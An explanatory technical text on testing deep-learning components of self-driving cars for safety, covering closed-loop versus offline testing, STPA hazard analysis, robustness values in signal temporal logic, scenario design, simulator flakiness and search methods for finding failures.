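# Testing deep-learning components in cyber-physical systems for safety, and how testing complements formal verification

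## Why a network's accuracy does not settle whether the system is safe

In a cyber-physical system, such as a self-driving car, a flight control system, a power grid or an insulin pump, software senses and controls physical processes. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, describe how sensors pass measurements to a controller, which decides what to do, and actuators such as brakes or valves then change something in the physical world. In many of these systems, a learned component, meaning one trained on examples, now does some of the work between sensing and acting. This component is usually a deep neural network, which turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic, using weights adjusted during training.

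Engineers can check whether such a system is safe by testing it, which means running it and watching what happens, or by formal verification, which means trying to prove mathematically that it meets a requirement. Either way, they first have to know what the system must do to be safe. The developers of a network usually know its accuracy on a set of labelled images, but this measures how often the network labels those images correctly, not whether the system is safe.

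### A car with 0.75 seconds to spare

A self-driving car might have four parts that work in sequence. A camera takes ten images a second, and a detector, the learned component, draws a box around each pedestrian and vehicle in the image. A planner, here an ordinary program, uses the boxes to set the car's speed and direction. The brakes carry out the planner's commands. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes this cycle in such a car: the command moves the car, so the camera captures a different scene, and the detector's next output depends on that scene. A system operates in a closed loop when its actions change what it senses next.

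A scenario is a setting of the environment for one test, such as the road, the weather and the other traffic. In one scenario, a car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a dry road while a pedestrian stands still in its lane, 30 m ahead. If the brakes slow the car by 6 m/s every second, the car needs v²/(2a) = 225/12 = 18.75 m to stop. That leaves 11.25 m, which the car covers in 0.75 s, so the detector can miss the pedestrian for at most 0.75 s if the car is to stop in time.

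A component error is a wrong output of the learned component, whether or not harm could follow, so each image in which the detector misses the pedestrian is a component error. A failure is a violation of a safety requirement by the whole system. Here, the requirement is that the car stop before any pedestrian in its lane. If the detector misses her in seven images in a row, it makes seven component errors, but the system does not fail, because the detector finds her after 0.7 s and the car stops 0.75 m short of her. If the detector also misses her in the eighth image, the car hits her at 3 m/s, which is a failure.

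Suppose that two detectors each see 1,000 images of a pedestrian and miss her in eight, so both have an accuracy of 99.2%. If the first detector's misses are isolated, each one delays the car's response by 1.5 m of travel, which has no noticeable effect. If the second detector's eight misses are consecutive and start when she is 30 m away, the car hits her.

The calculation so far lets the brakes bite at once. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, assume a delay of 0.3 s between sensor and actuator, and cite driving guidelines with braking rates of 4 to 8 m/s². With those values the same pedestrian at the same 30 m gives quite different margins:

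| Braking rate | Delay | Distance needed to stop | Longest miss that the car can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | none | 18.75 m | 0.75 s |
| 6 m/s² | 0.3 s | 23.25 m | 0.45 s |
| 8 m/s² | 0.3 s | 18.56 m | 0.76 s |
| 4 m/s² | 0.3 s | 32.63 m | none |

In the last row, the car hits the pedestrian although the detector made no error, so the remedy lies outside the network. The makers could lower the speed on slippery roads (about 12.8 m/s restores the margin to 0.45 s) or exclude such roads from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they intend the system to operate.

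Some kinds of component error can also be harmless. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a detector that mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian. The car still stops, as it should.

### Good scores on recorded data, bad driving

Accuracy scores mostly come from recorded data, where the network's output cannot affect what happens next. Kaul and colleagues point out that the standard scores also penalize missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. For three perception systems and two public collections of recorded drives, they calculated how much braking each error would have called for. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error. On one collection, a system that reported 40,172 phantom cars would have caused less needless braking than one that reported 36,239, because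 the second system's phantoms lasted longer. The share of dangerous errors may be even smaller, because the filter they used for possible collisions ignores lanes. On the same collection, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were outside the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues offer the method as a way to pick out errors worth a closer look, and state explicitly that it does not replace closed-loop tests.

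Many errors do not matter, but a worse problem is that errors too small to stand out can add up. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three networks that steer a car directly from camera images, each in 90 simulated scenarios and in two ways. In one test, the network's steering angles were compared with the correct ones on recorded images, and it passed if its average error was below 2.5°. In the other, the network drove the car, and it passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The three networks failed the driving test in 40 of the 53, 57 of the 75 and 53 of the 66 scenarios they had passed on steering error. In one drive, the car drifted more than 1.5 m from the centre even though every steering error was under 1°.

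These are old networks, from a public competition in 2016, and they drove badly almost everywhere, failing 72 to 76 of the 90 scenarios in the closed loop. Networks that passed the accuracy test in a scenario still failed there in the closed loop in 75% to 80% of cases, only slightly below the 80% to 84% failure rate over all scenarios. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as straight roads, under which the accuracy test could replace the closed-loop test, but found none that predicted agreement between the two with more than 71% accuracy.

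A small steering error puts the car slightly to one side, the next image shows the road from there, and the next error adds to the last. This mechanism is the same for older and newer networks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the general point that a test on recorded data scores a network in situations an expert driver produced, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations the network itself produced.

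Newer driving systems show the same gap, though its size depends on the score used. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for systems with both open-loop and closed-loop scores. For seven of them, the distance between the planned and the recorded path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score. A perfect predictor would reach −1, and with only seven systems, −0.36 could easily be chance. A more elaborate score, which also counts collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route, had a correlation of 0.90 over eight systems, where 1 is perfect. Recorded data can thus rank systems fairly well if the score is good, but a good rank is not enough to show that a car is safe. The collision part of the score had a correlation of only 0.45 on its own. This last number is weak evidence, because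 all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions and the closed-loop score also deducts points for driving too slowly. The system with the best collision score came fifth in the closed loop because it drove too slowly.

### Nothing to read

Testers of ordinary software can design tests from its specification and its code. Suppose the specification requires the planner to brake whenever an obstacle is nearer than the stopping distance plus two metres. A tester picks one distance just inside that limit and one just outside, then checks that both branches of the code have run. If the program handles both distances correctly, it will most likely handle nearby values on each side correctly too.

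Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so developers train a detector on labelled examples, which take the place of a specification. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop on verification, still lists the correctness of perception among the things that existing specification languages do not capture. Code coverage does not help the tester either, because the network applies the same multiplications and additions to every image, and a single photograph of an empty road runs all of the code. Whether the detector finds or misses a pedestrian depends on the weights. The tester also cannot assume that a correct result on one input will hold for similar inputs, because, as Sharifi and colleagues note, two similar inputs can produce very different outputs.

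A trained network with fixed weights is still deterministic, so the same image gives the same output every time, but people cannot tell in advance what that output will be. When several networks share control of a car's speed, Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models*, consider it unfeasible even to locate where in the program a violation arises.

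### Working backwards from harm

If an analyst cannot work out where to look from the network itself, they can examine the system around it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that starts from the harm and works back to its causes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) summarises its four steps, which for the car are as follows.

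The analyst first lists the losses, which are outcomes that must not happen, such as the death of a pedestrian. She then lists the hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, a car is in a hazardous state when it is closer to a pedestrian in its lane than its stopping distance. The pedestrian may still step aside, so this state does not always lead to an accident. The corresponding design constraint is that the car must always keep at least its stopping distance from anyone in its lane.

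Next she draws the control structure, which shows what each component controls and what information it uses. The planner is the controller and sends commands to the brakes. The camera and detector supply the feedback that the planner uses to build its model of the road. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) traces many loss scenarios to a wrong or incomplete model of this kind. In the car, the planner's model can be no more accurate than the detector's bounding boxes.

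**Unsafe control actions.** For each order she asks in what circumstances it would lead to a hazard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) gives four ways in which an order can be unsafe. For the order to brake they come out like this:

| The order is unsafe because the planner ... | Example |
|---|---|
| does not give it | A pedestrian stands in the lane and the car drives on |
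| gives it in the wrong situation | The car brakes hard on an empty road with a lorry close behind |
| gives it too early or too late | The order comes 0.8 s after the pedestrian is 30 m away |
| keeps it up too long or too briefly | The detector loses the pedestrian halfway and the planner releases the brakes |

A real car has many more control actions than this one. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), which adapts STPA to a safety standard for road vehicles, identifies 27 unsafe control actions for a fully automated car.

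**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst looks for two kinds of explanation for how a loss could occur. The planner may issue an unsafe order, for instance because the detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk and the lane looks empty. Or the planner may issue the right order but the car may not carry it out, as on the slippery road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s². STPA identifies this second case even though no part of the car is broken. A method that examines only how each part could break might well miss it.

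### Where the experts' list runs out

An experienced analyst can write "the detector misses a pedestrian" into a loss scenario within minutes, but she cannot know from experience when this happens, how long it lasts, or which speeds and roads it coincides with. She might reasonably guess dusk and dark clothes, but the real weakness could just as well be a wet road that reflects headlamps, or a pedestrian in front of a striped wall. Sharifi and colleagues judge expert methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of causes, "not sufficient" here because the parts of the system interact in complicated ways and the network is opaque. *UniSTPA* (2025) argues that STPA itself also falls short when one network does all the driving from camera to steering wheel, because the usual control diagram shows the network as a single box and leaves out hazards that come from unbalanced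 training data or a badly chosen training goal.

Hong and colleagues are more hopeful. They think developers could have foreseen many of the problems they later call unforeseeable if they had looked systematically. In their own trial, on an app that recommends hiking trails, they listed 1,159 hazards with a language model's help and merged them into 50, such as "recommends trails in dangerous conditions". This seems right about the kinds of harm, which careful people can foresee. It does not contradict Sharifi and colleagues, because somebody still has to run the system to find the exact conditions under which a particular network causes those harms.

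### What a test shows and what a proof shows

Running a system shows how it behaved in those runs. Ul Haq and colleagues described their simulated roads by 32 properties, which allow more than 2³² combinations, or over four billion. Each scenario took about half an hour to run, so one computer would need more than 200,000 years to run them all. They ran a little over 700 scenarios. Any conclusion about the remaining combinations is an inference from a sample, and its strength depends on how the engineer chose the sample.

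A proof covers every case in a described set at once. In the braking example, the stopping distance v²/(2a) grows with speed and shrinks with stronger braking, so it is at most 18.75 m for every speed up to 15 m/s and every braking rate of 6 m/s² or more (leaving out the delay). This proof does not cover a road that allows only 4 m/s², and its formula assumes that the road is level and the brakes respond at once. It also does not show whether the detector will report the pedestrian while she is still 18.75 m away, which is the point in doubt. Showing that would require a proof about the network and the images it receives. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that such methods did not yet scale to industrial-size systems, while testing, the industry's main practice, gave no formal assurance.

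An analyst judging the car's safety therefore begins with tests. She turns the requirement into something she can measure in a simulator and chooses the scenarios. Because each run is slow, she uses a search program to look for failures. Single failures are of limited use, so she works out the conditions in which they cluster, such as the light and speed at which the detector loses a pedestrian for more than 0.45 s. She enters those conditions in the hazard analysis, replacing the experts' guess. Then she estimates how high the failure rate could still be, given all the runs that went well. After the tests, she considers which properties of the network a computer can prove for a whole set of inputs, how the proofs and tests can support each other on the same car, and whether the two together are enough to let it drive.

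## Setting up the test: requirement, scenarios and simulator

An STPA hazard analysis might list the unsafe control action "the planner does not order the brakes when the vehicle ahead slows down". A program can't check a recorded drive against that sentence, because it doesn't specify how much the other vehicle must slow down or how long the planner may wait. The analyst needs a requirement that sets a limit on a quantity the simulator records and specifies when the limit applies. Here she chooses "always at least 1.5 m from the vehicle ahead". She must also choose the scenarios and the simulator. A mistake in any of these choices can cause the tests to miss a real danger or report a false one.

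### Turning the requirement into a number

A robustness value is a number that shows by how much a run satisfied or violated the requirement, which a pass or fail result does not. It is positive if the run satisfied the requirement and negative if the run violated it. For this requirement, the analyst calculates the value by subtracting 1.5 m from the gap at each recorded moment and keeping the smallest result.

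| | Recorded gaps (m) | Gap minus 1.5 m | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 6.0, 3.2, 1.9, 2.4 | 4.5, 1.7, 0.4, 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Second run | 5.0, 2.0, 1.1 | 3.5, 0.5, −0.4 | −0.4 |

Engineers often write such requirements in signal temporal logic. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a formal language for systems that mix digital and physical parts, and notes that its numerical values can guide a search for violations. A signal is a quantity recorded over time, such as the gap. The simplest formula compares some function of the signal at one moment with a constant, here gap ≥ 1.5. The operators "always" and "eventually" extend the comparison over an interval. "Always" takes the smallest value in the interval and "eventually" the largest, as *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate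 Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) explains. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. A value of exactly zero is inconclusive under the definition in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026).

The margin can also be measured in time. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes a second value that measures how far a run could shift in time before the verdict changed. In the earlier example, a detector that misses the pedestrian for 0.7 s leaves the car 0.75 m of space, or 0.05 s of time.

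A correct calculation can still mislead if the requirement is poor. A car that never moves can satisfy a requirement to keep its distance from other vehicles, so the analyst also needs to require that it reach its destination. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), a study that pairs a fast simulator with a slow one, counts a run of one driving system as a failure if the car comes within 0.5 m of another vehicle or misses its goal by more than 2 m. If the smallest gap is 0.9 m and the car stops 5 m from its goal, the two values are +0.4 and −3, and combining them with "and" gives the smaller value, −3. A search program given only this combined value would mostly find missed goals, since those produce the largest violations. The study avoids this problem by giving its search program the two distances separately.

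A fixed gap also does not account for speed. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 6 m behind a stopped lorry, is 0.4 s from impact but still scores +4.5. For vehicles that cut in, the SimFusion study therefore uses time to collision and counts anything below 0.5 s as a failure.

The recording interval can also hide a violation. Suppose the four gaps in the first run are recorded one second apart. When the gap is 1.9 m, the car is still closing in at 2.5 m/s, and braking reduces that speed by 6 m/s every second. The gap shrinks for another 0.4 s, to just under 1.4 m, then widens to 2.4 m by the next recording. The car broke the requirement, but the run still scores +0.4. With the 0.15 s step that Sorokin and colleagues used in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, the same braking could hide a dip of at most 2 cm below the smallest recorded gap.

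The limit is a matter of judgement. Ul Haq and colleagues allowed their cars to stray about a metre from the lane's centre, whereas Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, allowed 2.2 m. A drive that strays by 1.6 m scores about −0.6 under the first limit and +0.6 under the second. Failure rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare when their limits differ. It helps to store the raw distances, because an analyst can then change the limit without rerunning the tests.

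### From operating conditions to scenario parameters

The operational design domain might read "urban roads up to 54 km/h, day and night, in dry weather or rain". A simulator needs a value for each property of the scene, so the analyst turns this description into parameters, each with a range. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, start from an established model that divides the driving environment into six layers. For the scenario with a pedestrian in the lane, the layers might yield the following parameters:

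| Layer | Parameters | What the tests could miss without them |
|---|---|---|
| Road geometry | Slope from −6% to +6%, bends | Downhill at 6%, the car needs 20.8 m to stop instead of 18.75 m |
| Road furniture and rules | Railings, signs, marked crossings | A railing that hides half of the pedestrian |
| Temporary changes | Roadworks or none | Striped barriers behind her |
| Moving objects | Her distance, walking speed and clothes, other traffic | Dark clothes, or a lorry close behind |
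| Environment | Light, rain, grip | Dusk, or a wet road that reflects headlamps |
| Digital information | Correct or outdated speed limit in the map | A car that arrives too fast |

Shinde and colleagues combine such values with a list of 21 behaviours that a car or lorry must be able to perform. In their worked example, the vehicle has to change lanes on a three-lane motorway with lanes 3.6 m wide, on a rainy night with reduced grip, while another vehicle cuts into the target lane 1.5 s from a collision. They also adjust the pass criteria to the conditions, for example by raising the required time to collision by 20% for rain and darkness. They present the whole scheme as illustrative and do not measure how many failures such scenarios reveal.

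Some combinations of parameter values make no sense, so the parameters also need constraints. Ul Haq and colleagues, for example, capped the speed at 20 km/h on steep, curved roads. They drew their 32 properties from their simulator's settings and from the recorded drives that came with the networks. A list built this way omits any condition that appears in neither source, and the recorded drives showed only sunny weather.

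The effect of leaving a parameter out of the test depends on whether the simulator fixes it or varies it. Suppose the detector makes the car fail in 40% of runs at dusk and never at other times. If the simulator always uses midday light, the analyst will see no failures in any number of runs. The emergency-braking scenario in the SimFusion study has only three parameters (the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross), so a search over them cannot reveal a weakness that depends on the light. If the simulator picks the light at random, with dusk in a quarter of the runs, and the analyst does not record it, she sees failures in 10% of runs at every speed and distance, and they look like chance. To check whether an unrecorded setting is responsible, she can repeat a failed run with every simulator setting fixed, including those normally chosen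 at random. If the run now fails every time, she lets the settings vary again, one by one, until the outcome changes.

Ranges can also be too wide. If a pedestrian appears 15 m in front of a car that needs 18.75 m to stop, the car will hit her even with a perfect detector. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls this a false rejection and finds it common in methods that look for extreme situations without first working out what the vehicle can physically do. With braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 s, the shortest distance useful for testing the detector is 11.3 m at 10 m/s and 23.3 m at 15 m/s, so the lower limit of the range has to rise with speed. Scenarios below that limit don't test the network, but they still matter for the hazard analysis because they may require a lower speed.

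Li and colleagues also warn of false acceptance, where a test is so easy that passing it means little. In their example, a car approaches a green light from a distance and at a speed that let it drive straight through. The same problem would arise in the pedestrian scenario if the pedestrian stood 200 m away and the simulation stopped after five seconds. The analyst can guard against false acceptance by checking that the car responded, for example by braking.

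A car that copes with the hardest combinations will not necessarily cope with easier ones. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots for this consistency and found that most of them lacked it. The analyst therefore has to sample the middle of each range as well as its ends.

### Stored images or a whole drive

Offline testing gives the network stored images and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Online testing puts the network in a closed loop, usually in a simulator. Ul Haq and colleagues first compared these methods on two steering networks in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and added a third in their 2021 study. As the previous section described, the networks failed online in most of the scenarios they had passed offline.

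The opposite case, where a network makes large steering errors offline, is more useful to a tester with little time. Ul Haq and colleagues report that such errors always led to serious violations online. Offline testing could then serve as a quick first filter that rejects a bad network before anyone runs it in the simulator. The evidence is weak, however, because the three networks failed most scenarios online anyway, so one could have predicted most of those failures without the offline results.

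Later work has kept both offline and online tests. In the ensemble study, Sorokin and colleagues compare the offline test to a unit test in ordinary software, because it finds badly trained networks before they drive. Offline tests can also use real photographs, and they help explain failures found online. The analyst can save the images from the last seconds before a collision, label them and run the detector on them again. If the detector misses the pedestrian in eight consecutive images, the fault lies in the detector, but if it finds her in all of them, the analyst should look at the planner or the brakes.

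A closed-loop test may still leave out the learned component. The fast simulators in the SimFusion study do not render images. They give the driving software the true positions of other road users and use a simplified model of the car's motion. Such a simulator can be used to test a planner, but not to find out whether a detector misses a pedestrian at dusk.

### Runs that differ on repetition

A scenario is flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others when nothing has changed. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky. By contrast, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022)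 reports a rate of 1% to 5%, depending on what counted as a failure. These figures come from different set-ups, so neither predicts the rate in another. According to Sorokin and colleagues, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) showed in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that flakiness is common and can change test results significantly.

Both the simulator and the system under test can make a test flaky, meaning that its result changes between identical runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrent programs, whose order of execution can vary. Some driving software also uses random numbers on purpose. The detector itself is probably not a cause, because its weights are fixed.

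The analyst can check whether a simulator is repeatable by running the same scenario several times and comparing the paths. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) did this in CARLA with identical starting conditions and found significant differences. It recommends measuring how far each road user's path varies between repeats and taking the largest value over the run. The analyst can then compare that value with the robustness values. If the paths vary by up to 0.1 m, a result of +0.4 is probably a real pass, but if they vary by 0.7 m, the next run could easily fail. Before they began the ensemble study, Sorokin and colleagues drove each network ten times on each of 16 roads in every simulator. The distance from the lane's centre varied by less than 0.7 m and no run failed, which they judged good enough to continue. With a limit of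 2.2 m, though, variation of that size would cast doubt on the result of any run that strayed between 1.5 and 2.9 m from the centre.

A few repeats can miss a flaky scenario. If the car fails in 20% of runs, the chance that five runs all pass is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. After ten runs it is still 11%, and the analyst needs 14 to bring it below 5%. She cannot run every scenario that many times, so she should concentrate the repeats on scenarios whose robustness value is small compared with its variation between runs.

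It is less clear what to do with flaky scenarios. The 2022 study on test selection discarded them. Sorokin and colleagues ran each selected failure five more times in every simulator they used for checking, and accepted it only if the car failed every time. This rule suits a study that needs reproducible failures, but it is too strict for a safety analysis. A scenario in which the car crashes in 80% of runs has only a 33% chance of failing all five repeats in a single simulator, so the rule would probably reject it even though it is unsafe. The analyst should therefore record the share of runs that failed.

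She should also find the cause, because *SensoDat* (2024) points out that a flaky test may come from the test code alone rather than a fault in the system. She compares the log of a passing run with that of a failing run and looks for the first difference. If the car is in the same position but the images differ, the cause is in the drawing software. If the images and their timing match but the steering commands differ, the cause is in the driving software. If the commands match but the car moves differently, the cause is in the physics.

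### Simulators that disagree

A scenario can give the same result every time in one simulator and the opposite result every time in another. Repeating the test in one simulator will not reveal this, so the analyst needs a second simulator. In one example from the ensemble study, a network driving along a 70 m road with three bends stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG.

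Sorokin and colleagues used these three simulators to test three lane-keeping networks of different designs. A search program looked for roads on which the car left its lane, either in one simulator or in two at once. They then reran a selection of these failures in the simulators the search had not used. On average, 47% of the selected failures recurred when the search had used one simulator, compared with 70% when it had used two at once. An older method, which searches in two simulators separately and merges the results, reached 65%. The comparison is slightly uneven because a failure found in one simulator had to recur in five repeat runs in each of two others, while a failure found in a pair had to do so in only one.

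The results behind these averages vary widely between networks. BeamNG paired with Donkey gave 99% and 98% for two of the networks but only about 25% for the third, for which BeamNG paired with Udacity gave 80%. Sorokin and colleagues suspect that BeamNG differs from Donkey mainly in how the cars move and from Udacity mainly in how the scenes look, and that each network is more sensitive to one of these differences than to the other. If they are right, the analyst should choose a second simulator that differs from the first in whatever her network depends on, which for a pedestrian detector would be the images.

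A program trained to predict where two simulators would disagree mostly predicted disagreement on roads whose results fell between a clear pass and a clear failure. This fits the robustness values, since a small difference in steering can turn +0.2 into −0.2 but will rarely turn +3 into a failure. A single simulator is therefore least reliable near the border between passing and failing.

The gap is wider between a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. In the SimFusion study, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both kinds. The pairs agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and on 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. Most of the agreement was on passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. The study's precision and recall figures imply that if each simulator had reported as many failures as it did, but in randomly chosen scenarios,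 the pairs would still have agreed on about 78% and 67% of scenarios. The fast simulators reproduced 11% of the slow simulator's failures for one system and 25% for the other. Sorokin and colleagues write that the fast simulators missed failures more often than they raised false alarms, but the study's precision and recall figures imply the reverse.

When the test involved another car cutting in, six searches in the fast simulator, each covering at least 600 scenarios, found no failure that the slow simulator confirmed. Searches run only in the slow simulator found an average of 129 failures in 320 scenarios.

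SimFusion is designed to use the fast simulator only where it can be trusted. A program learns from scenarios run in both simulators where the two are likely to agree, and sends all other scenarios to the slow one. On average, this found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the slow simulator alone, with 31% fewer slow runs. The method is good for finding failures, but its passes are not always reliable. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and ran them in the slow one, where 20% failed in the braking scenario and 16% in the FrenetiX scenario.

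A failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real. In the ensemble study, the car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other two simulators. If the real car steers like the one in Udacity, then Udacity's result is correct even when it differs from the majority. Simulators can also agree and still miss a failure. All three showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather, so none of them could have revealed a weakness in rain.

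### From the simulator to the road

The last comparison is between the simulator and reality, and part of it can be done without driving a car. Ul Haq and colleagues took the 5,614 recorded images that served as test data for their networks and tried to imitate them in a simulator. Of 100 random simulated drives, 92 required steering close to that in some stretch of the recording. They then compared each network's average steering error on the real and simulated images in each pair. For two networks, the errors differed by less than 2.5° in about 96% of the pairs. For the third, this was true in only 66%. In all the remaining pairs it did worse on the simulated images, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to the texture of real ones, so testing this network in a simulator would overstate its error on real images.

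Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones, but their standard was generous. They allowed a difference of 2.5°, which was also the error at which a network failed the offline test. A network with an error of 0.5° on real images and 2.9° on simulated ones would therefore count as consistent, even though it passes on the real images and fails on the simulated ones. The comparison also covered only sunny weather, so an analyst who cares about dusk and rain needs photographs taken in those conditions.

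The tester has to drive the car to check its motion. Li and colleagues compare three settings for this. Public roads give the tester the least control, closed tracks give more because the tester decides how the other road users move, and simulators give the most. Since rare combinations of conditions seldom occur on public roads, a track is the natural place to repeat selected scenarios from the simulator.

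It helps to test the parts before the whole. The analyst first has the car brake from 15 m/s on the track, without the network. If it needs 21 m to stop but the simulator predicts 18.75 m, the real braking rate is about 5.4 m/s². With the pedestrian 30 m ahead and no delay, the detector can miss the pedestrian for at most 0.6 s, not 0.75 s. The analyst corrects the braking rate in the simulator. Next, she photographs a dummy pedestrian on the track, rebuilds the same scene in the simulator and runs the detector on both sets of images. If it finds the dummy in one set and misses it in the other, the simulated images are the problem.

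After the braking and camera tests, she repeats whole runs on the track, choosing some that passed easily in simulation, some that passed narrowly and some that failed. Suppose the simulator gave robustness values of +2.0, +0.9, +0.4 and −0.6 m, and the track runs give +1.4, +0.4, −0.1 and −1.1 m. The simulator overestimates robustness by 0.5 to 0.6 m each time, so for similar scenarios she can treat any simulated robustness below 0.6 m as a possible failure. If the differences had ranged from −1 m to +1 m, no fixed correction would help, and she would have to return to the braking and camera tests to find out why.

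## Searching for failures when each simulation is expensive

Once the analyst trusts her simulator, she has to decide which scenarios to run. Ul Haq (2022), in *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems*, reports that one scenario in CARLA took five to ten minutes, so one computer can run 12 to 24 in two hours. If the car fails in 1% of all possible scenarios, 24 random ones have a 21% chance of including a failure. For a 95% chance, she needs about 300, which take 25 to 50 hours. Falsification, the search for a run that violates a requirement, uses the robustness values of earlier runs to choose the next scenario, to try to find a failure sooner.

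### Sampling without feedback

In random sampling, the analyst draws a value for each parameter from its range and runs a simulation with those values. Each run is independent of the others, so many computers can run simulations at once and the sampling can't become trapped in one region of the parameter ranges. If she draws conditions as often as they occur in real use, she can also estimate the failure rate, which she can't do from a directed search.

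Combinatorial sampling spreads the runs more evenly. The tester divides each range into a few values, and a program picks scenarios until every combination of values of any four parameters has occurred at least once. Ten parameters with three values each give 59,049 possible scenarios, but fewer than 250 cover every four-way combination. For the settings Ul Haq used in CARLA, the program needed 587 scenarios, or 49 to 98 hours of simulation. This method finds a weakness that needs dusk, dark clothes, a wet road and a bend together, provided that those four conditions are enough to trigger it and that it shows at the chosen values. The runs miss a weakness that appears only at a light level between "noon" and "dusk".

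### Breeding scenarios from earlier ones

Evolutionary search starts with a small population of random scenarios and simulates them all. Selection keeps those with the lowest robustness values as parents. Crossover then mixes the parameters of two parents, and mutation changes a value slightly. Suppose the robustness value is the distance left when the car stops in front of the pedestrian:

| Scenario | Speed | Pedestrian's distance | Light | Robustness value |
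|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 15 m/s | 30 m | Dusk | +0.4 |
| Second parent | 12 m/s | 24 m | Noon | +0.9 |
| Child after crossover | 15 m/s | 24 m | Dusk | Not yet known |
| Child after mutation | 15 m/s | 25 m | Dusk | Not yet known |

The program simulates the children, keeps the lowest values from both generations and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out.

With two requirements, each scenario has two scores, so they can't be ranked by a single number. NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm for optimizing several objectives, compares scenarios in pairs. Suppose scenario A scores +0.4 on distance to other vehicles and +1.5 on lane keeping, B scores +1.0 and +0.2, and C scores +1.2 and +1.8. C is further from a violation than A and B on both requirements, so it ranks below them. A is closer to violating the distance requirement and B is closer to violating the lane-keeping requirement,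 so NSGA-II ranks them equally. Among equally ranked scenarios, it selects those whose scores differ most from the others'.

With six requirements, almost every scenario beats each of the others on at least one, so the ranking no longer separates them. MOSA, a test-generation algorithm, instead takes each requirement separately and looks for the scenario that comes closest to violating it. When a scenario violates a requirement, MOSA archives the scenario and concentrates on the remaining requirements. FITEST does the same but also shrinks the population of scenarios as fewer requirements remain.

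Evolutionary search needs many generations to work, so the time each test takes matters, as Ul Haq's two experiments with it show. In the first, each test was a single simulated image of a face, on which a network had to locate 27 points. A variant of MOSA produced severe errors for more than 93% of the points, compared with 41% for random search. These were component errors, since a misplaced point does not cause harm by itself. In the second experiment, each test was a drive in CARLA. MOSA and FITEST completed only about five generations in two hours and did not do significantly better than random search.

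### Letting a cheap model choose the next run

A surrogate model is a small statistical model that predicts the robustness value of a scenario from those already simulated. It runs much faster than the simulator, so a search program can try thousands of scenarios on it and simulate only a few. The model should also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. One way to do this is to train several models of different types and measure how much their predictions differ.

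Suppose the surrogate has examined three candidates. The analyst subtracts twice the uncertainty from each prediction, which gives a pessimistic but still plausible value:

| Candidate | Predicted robustness | Uncertainty | Prediction minus twice the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

She simulates the second candidate first. It has the highest prediction, but the model is so uncertain about that part of the space that a failure there is quite possible. Suppose the run gives +1.1. She adds the result to the data and retrains the model. Its uncertainty around that scenario falls, which makes the third candidate the most promising. She chose the factor of two herself. With any factor below 1.125, the third candidate would have come first, and a larger factor sends more runs into unexplored parts of the space.

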